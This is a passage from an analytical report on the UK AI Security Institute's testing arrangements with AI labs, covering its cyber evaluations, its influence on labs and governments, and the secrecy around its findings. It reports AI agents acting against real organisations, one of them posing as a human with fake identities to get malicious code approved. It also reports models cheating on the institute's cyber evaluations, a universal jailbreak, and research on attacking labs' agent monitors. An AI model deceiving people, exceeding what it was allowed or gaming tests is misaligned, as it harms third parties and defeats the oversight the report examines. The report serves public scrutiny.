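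Onwurah objected two days later. In her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the job a "global lobbying role" and said the ARIA chair's plan to stay in that post created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for him to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. She also asked whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

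Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah in reply that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August that would have let him stay. Under these safeguards, Clifford was to take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA was to protect information that the company could use. For a transition period ending on 6 November, the government added stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports on how the safeguards were working. McDonald said he was confident in the arrangements but had asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process.

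The conflict Onwurah raised concerned ARIA. No public evidence shows that Clifford's move affected UK AISI's access or its findings about Anthropic. The move gives Anthropic someone who knows from the summit how the British government negotiates with AI companies. Officials who can expect similar offers may be less inclined to antagonise a future employer. This is a general risk, and one appointment is not enough to establish how often it has any effect.

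### Regulatory capture and the need to deal with the labs

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. In 2024 a House of Lords committee asked for stronger safeguards in DSIT and the regulators against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Capture can happen without bad faith, because officials who depend on companies for models, information and colleagues may gradually adopt the companies' view of which problems matter.

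The same committee thought the debate on AI safety had focused too heavily on catastrophic risks at the expense of immediate ones. Under the capture interpretation, this focus suits the labs because it takes attention away from copyright, discrimination and other complaints that could cost them money now. UK AISI is not a regulator, so capture would show up in what it chooses to study, what it keeps quiet about and what ministers decide on its advice.

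There is some evidence that labs gain regulatory goodwill from voluntary access. Officials dropped their request for model weights in 2023 to stay on good terms with the labs, and Irving has said openly that the institute wants to preserve those relationships. Politico, quoted by The Week, wrote that Narayan had kept his "good standing with the tech industry" as he rose through government.

The institute has nonetheless published results that must have been unwelcome to the labs, including a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the unsanctioned attacks by Mythos 5. These results are better evidence of its independence than its November letter to Burnham, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Amodei and other lab leaders issue similar warnings, so an institute captured by the labs could also have written that letter.

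The usual reply to the charge of capture is that a government cannot understand frontier models without dealing with the companies that make them. Britain has no frontier language model of its own, and Narayan told MPs that he did not intend to spend huge sums of public money on one. Ritchie and colleagues add that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Without the labs' cooperation, officials would have to rely on public products and whatever the companies chose to publish, leaving them even more dependent on the industry's account.

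This reply is a good defence of testing, but officials could test unreleased models without accepting £200 million in credits or putting the companies' products into public services. Those arrangements need a separate justification, such as better vaccines or cheaper services.

### UK AISI's name in lab publications

When labs mention UK AISI in their own publications, some give far more information about the model than others. The table compares four of these mentions.

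| Who used the name | What a reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, August 2025, naming UK AISI among the testers of its models | Some testing took place | When it happened, how long it lasted, what it found |
| Anthropic, June 2024, stating that UK AISI had tested a near-final Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Testing came before release | How deep the access went |
| Anthropic, July 2026, using UK AISI's simulated networks to place Claude Opus 5 between two other models | A comparative result on cyber skills | How the model would do with more time and better tools |
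| OpenAI, September 2025, describing faults that UK AISI found | What went wrong and some of the fixes | How many faults remained |

A company gets some credit for any of these mentions, and the vaguest carries the least risk of embarrassment. OpenAI's account was the most useful to readers, but it required the company to admit that outsiders had repeatedly defeated its safeguards.

Like other readers, people who rank labs on safety have few comparable facts to work with. The Society for Computers & Law reports that companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, while the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A ranking based only on whether an outside body tested each model would give the same credit for a week with a near-final model as for months of work on its safeguards. It could also mark a lab down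 because a test was not disclosed.

The clearest reputational effect so far is the harm to a lab that has no test to cite, as when parliamentarians complained publicly about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is much less evidence that citing the institute wins a lab customers or investors, though it might reasonably reassure a bank or hospital choosing a supplier.

The effect on staff is also uncertain. Engineers who worry about the technology may prefer a company that lets outsiders check its work. But the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one of the institute's closest partners, in September 2026 and criticised AI companies for failing to "act responsibly". In evidence to the business committee, former employees complained of commercial pressure and of contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. Outside testing of the finished product does little to address either complaint.

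### Mistaking a test for approval

UK AISI has no pass mark, but people write as though it does. The full headline of IBTimes UK's August article said that regulation could follow if technology companies "fail voluntary safety tests", but Narayan was talking about the voluntary system as a whole. Maynard told MPs that the institute was "responsible for our safety", though it cannot stop a lab from releasing a model.

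Maynard also gave examples of what a mention of the institute can leave out. He told the committee that UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that its results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He said the evaluations were "present in the safety cards", meaning the companies' system cards, and offered the committee more detail.

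His answer established that the tests took place, but Maynard had asked how complete they were. Both could have been right. A lab can truthfully report that UK AISI tested its model even if the testers ran out of time or never saw the released version, and a busy reader will probably remember only that a government body tested it.

The government has its own reasons not to correct this impression. Narayan told the committee that he wanted Britain to be the best place in the world for "assuring the quality of models", which suggests a stronger verdict than the institute gives. When a minister cites a company's system card to defend the government's oversight, and the company cites the government's testers to defend its model, each gains credibility from the other. If a model the institute had tested then caused serious harm, both would find it harder to explain that the test had never been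 an approval.

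## What the government gains in information and influence

The government gains information when access lets officials learn something about a model that they could not have learned from the public product or the lab's own publications. It gains influence when access leads a lab or another government to do something it would not otherwise have done. The government can gain one without the other, for example by learning about a problem that it cannot get the lab to fix.

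Gains in information are easier to prove than gains in influence. Proving that the government gained information takes a dated finding that officials did not already know. Proving influence requires knowing what the lab was planning, showing that the plan changed, and ruling out other causes, such as the lab's own tests or pressure from Washington. Labs seldom publish their plans, so there would be little public evidence of British influence even if that influence were large.

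### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its results six days later. The testers had connected the model to the target networks and told it to attack them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Two years before the evaluation, the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks.

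Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

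The test may have understated what the model can do, because the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. But the network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no defenders or defensive software and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

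Mythos Preview failed a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory or power station.

Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so officials could not have run these tests from an ordinary account. They already knew from Anthropic that the model was dangerous. The institute added a measurement from testers with no commercial interest in the model, on a scale it had already used for other companies' models.

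This knowledge went out of date quickly. By early May, UK AISI had reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public with safeguards, was the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Ministers therefore had at most a few weeks between learning that a restricted model could take over a weakly defended network and seeing a comparable model go on sale.

### Zero Energy, November 2026

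The institute concluded in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. It spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

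Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists the network's main protections: separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The testers asked each model to gain administrative control of the research zone and gave it no other guidance.

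Zero Energy has no planted attack route, unlike The Last Ones, so a model had to discover one that its testers didn't know about (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute tested three OpenAI models and calculated the costs from OpenAI's public prices.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
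| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released the two Astra models about ten weeks apart, yet the newer one took roughly a third as long. Twelve successes in a row rule out luck as the main explanation, but they don't prove that the model will always succeed, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage them about once in 20 tries.

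Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. This is the best evidence that access gives the state new information, because the people with the most experience of testing these models had expected the model to fail.

Part of the surprise may come from a mistake in the test. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers' admission that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login credentials. The prediction was about a network without this fault. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and failed every time, so the improvement between OpenAI's July model and its September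 one is real. The institute plans a new version that will test models from both outside and inside the network.

The institute listed other limits. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. The testers kept it disconnected from the internet, a sensible precaution after agents in an earlier test acted against real organisations.

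The institute nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post. That fairly describes the models, which might do better with more money, better tools or a human directing them. It would be misleading about the danger to a company with active security staff, because the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. The test also did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

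### What officials would have known without access

OpenAI had already placed both Astra models in the critical category for cyber risk under its own safety framework. Officials could have read that classification without testing the models. They can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and in July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of one, Kimi K3.

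Access to closed models matters mainly because it includes versions without safeguards. On an ordinary account, many attempts at Zero Energy would have ended in a refusal.

Testing several companies' models over several years also lets the government see trends that a single pre-launch test could not show. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that success rates on the institute's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute thought the models were still unlikely to manage this in real conditions.

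Some of this information is less reliable than it looks. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that raising the limit on computing power changed the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. It has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and says it expects to test other labs' models later. Until it does, officials cannot say how far the latest models from Anthropic or Google DeepMind would get.

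### How the findings reached the NCSC, the Prime Minister and MPs

Findings about hacking lead to decisions most directly, because the NCSC already advises British organisations on defence. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, accompanied the institute's Zero Energy results on 1 December. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

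Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, apply security updates within hours, and disconnect old equipment that can't be updated or monitored. He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

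He also expected open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on the UK AI Security Institute's finding that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. But the institute's published range was four to seven months, which points to some time between January and April, counting from Astra's release in September. The estimate is rough because the institute measured the gap on 70 narrow tasks, and open-weight models could be further behind on a long attack against a defended network.

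Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice was new, so the test gave organisations a reason to act sooner but didn't change what they should do. It is too early to know whether they have followed the advice.

The April evaluation had a weaker link to official action. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders, ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned that new AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. They signed it on 15 April, two days after the institute published its Mythos results. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, mentioned those results in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), but described the letter as following the announcement of the new models themselves.

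Anthropic's announcement might have been enough to prompt the letter. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that the Chancellor also warned banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws. But the institute's test gave ministers an independent reason to believe Anthropic, which benefits when its product sounds powerful.

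The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their broadest warning to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

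According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter reported that Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors admitted that they did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and that much of their data came from the developers' own estimates. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress.

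This evidence depended less on testing than the Zero Energy results did. Anthropic had announced the 26% figure in September, as Reuters reported. UK AISI's regular contact with the labs may have helped it interpret such figures or obtain others, but a government without model access could have quoted many of them.

The directors also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that gets a model shortly before launch learns about it months after the company started using it. If the greatest danger comes from AI that builds more AI inside a lab, testing tied to release dates will miss some of the models that matter most.

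On 30 November Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to the Liaison Committee. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. He had also received the Zero Energy findings before he spoke, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the results reached the Prime Minister in less than three weeks.

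Burnham announced several measures that day, including a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, a review of every department's cyber defences and international talks on AI safety. A cyber-attack had forced parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and officials suspected that the attackers had used AI. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

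The attack that broke a benefits website is enough to explain the review of cyber defences, but not why Burnham spoke at length about machines that improve themselves. The institute was probably the main source for that part of his statement, although he had also discussed the pace of progress with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

The institute's testers can inform the Prime Minister within weeks, but the MPs who scrutinise him have had a harder time getting information from it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director on 7 September to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's July request for a meeting.

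### Influence over the labs' releases

The best evidence that UK AISI influences labs is that they have fixed faults it reported. These fixes show that a lab will change part of a product, usually in a way that also benefits the lab. Delaying or cancelling a release would be a much bigger sacrifice, and there appears to be no documented case of a lab doing either because of a British finding.

The release of GPT-5.5 comes closest to a test of the government's influence. After UK AISI's testers found and reported a universal jailbreak, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards and said it had fixed the problem. It also said that other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But it released the model before UK AISI could check the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that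 the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

GPT-6 Astra also went on sale although OpenAI probably knew that UK AISI had found the model taking actions outside its instructions. The institute published its report on the model's unsanctioned attacks in simulations more than three weeks after the release, but an analyst's account of the launch, Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, already mentions the finding.

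OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the Zero Energy test. It told reporters that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the released version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra checks for users who wanted wider access. These measures are poor evidence of British influence, because OpenAI had already put the model in its critical risk category and would have needed them anyway.

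Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but it announced that decision six days before UK AISI published anything. The institute could have given private advice before then, but Anthropic's own fear of misuse is enough to explain the decision.

Influence of this kind could leave no public trace. A lab has little reason to announce that officials persuaded it to wait, and outsiders would not notice a delay of a few days. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star. But ministers would gain a lot from announcing that British testers had stopped a dangerous release, and when Narayan defended the institute's record to Parliament, he cited vulnerabilities that labs had fixed. Any delays were probably few and short.

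The government may have more influence earlier in a model's development. In July 2026 UK AISI published lessons from attacking the systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. A lab that improved its monitors as a result would be safer during the months before release, when pre-release testing can't help. In October the institute set out the technical practices it thinks developers need most urgently. If a lab adopted one of those practices and explained that it had not planned to, that would be evidence of influence.

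Labs can also influence the government. In September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, Burnham faced a question about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### Influence on other governments

Britain's influence on Australia is the easiest to trace. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told the New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. In May 2026 the two institutes agreed to share research findings and good practice in testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving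 AI security risks* presents the agreement as part of Britain's wider work with testing bodies abroad.

Shen's account is better evidence than a joint press release because she saw how the advice reached Australian officials. It also shows the limits of the British example, since Australia has copied the testing body but is now preparing a law to make companies accept independent evaluation instead of relying on a voluntary arrangement.

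The claim that Britain influenced the United States is weaker. The New York Times reported some similarities between the British approach and the vetting rules that the White House was considering in May 2026. But American officials had their own testing institute and reasons to worry about Mythos, so they could have arrived at similar rules alone. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes like Britain's, but it is hard to say how much Britain influenced them without an account of how each began.

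Access to models could give Britain technical authority, because officials who have tested unreleased models have an advantage when they draft rules for testing them. 10 Downing Street said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 group of large economies meets next, in Miami. Burnham's chance to propose the Manchester Compact at the G20 does not come from access, since Britain would have held the group's 2027 presidency anyway.

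The institute's directors described the first drafts as voluntary industry standards that will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research and risk management. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. If the G20 adopts the British drafts and labs then change their practice, Britain will have gained influence through its technical work. Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

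He also offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, which would help governments that cannot afford their own testers. The institute can share its methods and test open-weight models for anyone, but it would need a lab's consent to show a foreign government an unreleased closed model, and probably to share confidential findings about one. Labs might welcome one British test in place of a dozen national ones, but they might also share less with Britain if they expected twenty governments to read the results.

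### Whether information is enough without power

A government can use information without power over the company that supplied it. The NCSC can warn hospitals and businesses, ministers can fund defences, and the Prime Minister can raise the subject with other leaders. Even a legal power to block a model would do little against an attacker abroad who used the same model on British networks. If open-weight models reach Astra's level in 2027, blocking any one closed model would only have delayed the danger. On this view, access is useful because it gives the government advance notice.

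Access also lets ministers use the government's own testers to check companies' claims about what their models can do. Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework".

The main objection is that a state can learn of a danger but be unable to act on it. With GPT-5.5, officials did not know whether the fix worked, and the model went on sale anyway. Ritchie argues that binding rules on the most powerful models made sense in 2024 because of what AI might one day do, and that AI can now do those things. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, since labs are unlikely to open up voluntarily.

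How much this objection matters depends on what defenders can do with a warning. A company can patch its systems, although it may struggle to do so in time. The NCSC's public advice on Zero Energy came about two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A warning that a model can help people make a pathogen is less useful, because vaccines usually take far longer than two weeks. A warning is least useful if a lab loses control of a model it is using internally, because the harm would start inside the company and the government might know only what the company had told it.

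In the GPT-5.5 case, officials lacked the right to finish checking OpenAI's repair before launch. They needed only that modest power, not a veto over the model. There is no sign that ministers insisted on a delay, though supporters of the present arrangement could reply that OpenAI might have granted a few more days if ministers had.

### What the testing costs

The institute's budget averages £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, which would raise the average to £90 million a year if they spread it over the same four years. The November Budget put a further £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's office did not say how much of that would go to the institute.

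Salaries probably make up less than half of the spending. If all of the roughly 100 technical staff earned £145,000, the maximum below senior leadership, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of average annual spending. The rest covers other staff, computing, contractors and grants for outside research. In February 2026 the institute announced that total funding for its AI alignment research programme, which it runs with partners, had reached £27 million.

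Running a test can be cheap. If the median costs are close to the averages, the 23 successful Zero Energy runs used about $7,000 worth of OpenAI's models at public prices. Building the network, however, took the institute and a specialist contractor five months of work. The institute had expected to use it for several months, but two models solved it the first time it was used. If models keep improving this quickly, the government will have to keep paying for new tests to get the same information from its access.

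## Who controls publication of the findings

Only part of what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learns from its tests becomes public. When it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it said it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. When MPs ask for more, ministers cite "commercial and security sensitivities". Those sensitivities explain some of the secrecy, but ministers also have diplomatic and political reasons to keep quiet.

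### Commercial, security, diplomatic and political secrecy

The table shows who gains from each kind of secrecy and how long the reason for it lasts. The last column gives the closest exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets people request information from public bodies.

| Reason | What stays secret | Who gains | How long the reason lasts | Closest exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
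| Commercial | An unreleased model, its launch date, the design of its safeguards | The lab, and UK AISI if labs share more as a result | Mostly until launch, longer for designs | Commercial interests; information given in confidence |
| Security | Jailbreaks, weapons knowledge | The public, and the lab whose faults stay out of the news | Until the lab fixes the fault; indefinitely for weapons knowledge | National security |
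| Diplomatic | Exchanges with Washington and other governments | Ministers and the other government | As long as disclosure would damage relations | International relations |
| Political | Whatever a minister would rather not discuss | The minister, and any lab that would be embarrassed | Until silence costs more than an answer | None for embarrassment, though one for policy-making covers some advice |

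These reasons for withholding findings often overlap. If UK AISI finds a way past the filters of a product already on sale, officials can withhold the method on security grounds, but also withholding the fact that the filters failed mainly protects the lab. Someone whose request for information is refused can't tell which reason applied. Diplomatic secrecy became more relevant in 2026, when the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for AI security, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

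UK AISI also keeps secrets from the labs. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said in its evaluations policy that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A lab with the test questions could train its model on them, and the scores would then mean little. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by the institute, also suggested "non-logging guarantees", promises by a lab not to record what the testers send to the model.

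### What is known of the confidentiality terms

Labs might want similar protection through publication review, the right to see findings about their models before publication and to ask for changes, delay or omission. This right could range from a chance to correct errors to a veto. No published terms show whether any lab has this right.

DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no clause on confidentiality or on publishing findings. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind requires both sides to follow data protection law and to make a separate agreement before they process personal data, but it doesn't mention publication either. The testing agreements might settle these questions, but they are not public, so outsiders don't know whether a lab can delay a report, how long any duty of confidence lasts, or whether the government may warn the public over a lab's objection.

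The institute's stated policy gives it wide discretion over what to publish. In February 2024 it said it aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It set no deadline and did not say who would choose the results or whether a lab could object. Nine months later Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

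More is known about how the institute handles secrets internally. According to its October 2024 post, it gives each main AI company and each pre-release test a code name for staff to use when discussing tests. It divides its staff into groups with named members, who see only what their work requires. It also tries to report its findings to the lab before launch, which gives the lab time to object but does not in itself give it a right to change the report.

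UK AISI has published findings that a lab would probably have preferred to keep private. In August 2026 it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an account of agents that had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst incident, The Indian Express reported, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code. Narayan's statement mentioned only "two leading frontier AI models". Neither lab blocked publication, but the account doesn't show whether either could have, and outsiders can't see what earlier drafts contained.

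### Freedom of information

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act covers its testing agreements. There appears to be no public record of a request for them or a ruling on one.

The nearest known request was made in September 2025 to the culture department, which does not test models. It covered all the department's legal agreements, including access agreements, with a list of companies that included Anthropic. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2025) withheld everything, saying that answering would exceed the Freedom of Information Act's cost limit, so its refusal does not show whether it held any such agreement. The Cabinet Office would find it harder to refuse a request for one named testing agreement on cost grounds.

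A narrower request has succeeded. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the technology department had confirmed to a consultancy that it had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI. The answer concerned the use of OpenAI's products, not the testing of its models, but it shows that officials will sometimes answer questions about their dealings with a lab.

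A freedom of information case suggests what might happen if the government refused even to say whether it held a test report. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of language models such as ChatGPT. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). After Elsbury appealed to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, HMRC said it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The commissioner accepted this, but the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) replaced that decision and gave HMRC a deadline to comply or to serve a refusal notice with its reasons.

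The tribunal's decision does not bind later tribunals, and HMRC could still argue for withholding the contents. The decision is a useful analogy, though, because a department that has already confirmed something will struggle to argue that confirming it again would do harm. The government has confirmed tests of several named models, so it would have a weak case for refusing to say whether it held reports on them. It could still withhold the reports on commercial or security grounds, but for most exemptions it would have to show that the public interest favoured secrecy.

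### Anonymous results, named reports and undisclosed tests

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024 without naming the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported five models, labelled red, purple, green, blue and yellow, although the institute's October post counted four. The institute found that even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards.

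All these models were already public, so hiding their names did not protect an unreleased product. It may have kept attackers from learning which model was easiest to break, but they could have found out by testing the models themselves. It also kept customers from using the results to choose the safest model, and no lab had to answer for its results.

The Trends Report repeated this practice with two years of data. A government factsheet gave transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing it. The report showed that protections varied greatly, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported, but it did not identify whose protections were weak.

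Reporting only totals can hide as much as withholding the models' names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymous models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4 per 100 attempts, but a buyer would need to know whether they were spread evenly across the models or came mostly from a few.

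Anonymity may let the institute publish unfavourable results that it would otherwise have to leave out, because a lab has little reason to resist a finding that nobody can trace to it.

Reports that name the models cover fewer of them in more depth. At the time of Raconteur's article, the UK AI Security Institute had published detailed evaluations of only two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both included unflattering results. The testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in several ways, and o1 did worse than the older GPT-4o at general reasoning and coding. The 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out after the labs had announced the models. The institute has more freedom with open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which is in its list of 2026 posts, because it can test them without the developer's cooperation.

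Some findings reach the public mainly through the lab. In September 2025, the public learned of faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards mainly from the companies' own accounts, which AISI welcomed in a post. Even basic facts about a government test can come from the lab. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic document as their source that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

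Other tests remain undisclosed, and outsiders cannot count them. In early 2024 the Chancellor announced in the Budget that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment, but the institute had still not named the model that May. The official total is little help because it was the same in October 2025 and July 2026, although the institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between those dates. Narayan gave the total as over 30 models in October, according to Parallel Parliament, and DSIT gave the same figure in July.

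### How private testers compare

METR and Apollo Research face similar pressures because they depend on labs for access to unreleased models. METR publishes its own evaluation reports, and outsiders know some of the limits on its work, such as having to take OpenAI's word about the company's internal findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements as one protection for labs. Such an agreement can cover the model's architecture and the design of its filters while leaving the tester free to publish its findings, or it can require the lab's approval for every sentence the tester publishes. A reader needs to know the terms to judge whether the lab controlled the tester's conclusions.

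Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. Standard publication terms would protect a small organisation from having to give up its independence to win its next contract.

### Whether labs share more when the government publishes less

The main argument for confidentiality is that it makes labs more candid. Showing testers a prototype filter or a model without safeguards could embarrass a lab. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks to a lab if testers find worrying behaviour and the public hears of it. If labs expected every finding to appear in the press, they could offer a later version, fewer days of access or none, and the government would learn less.

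OpenAI's work on biological safeguards gives some support for this. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access for that project and wrote the detailed public account of the results itself. But it also kept cooperating after the institute published unfavorable findings. UK AISI reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and later named GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of the July incidents, and OpenAI still provided GPT-6 Astra before release.

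Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. Its Mythos 5 model accounted for most of the misconduct that UK AISI disclosed in August, and in September the company withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House had asked the labs to hold models back, which is enough to explain the decision, although it could look like retaliation.

A lab under suspicion may even want its tester to publish. Semafor reported that in September 2026 Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had already reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That promise would do little to reassure the public if the institute's conclusions stayed private.

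The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for the details of a finding than for the fact that a test took place. Labs announce UK AISI's involvement when it suits them, so they can hardly regard that involvement as a trade secret once a model is on sale.

### A serious danger found a week before launch

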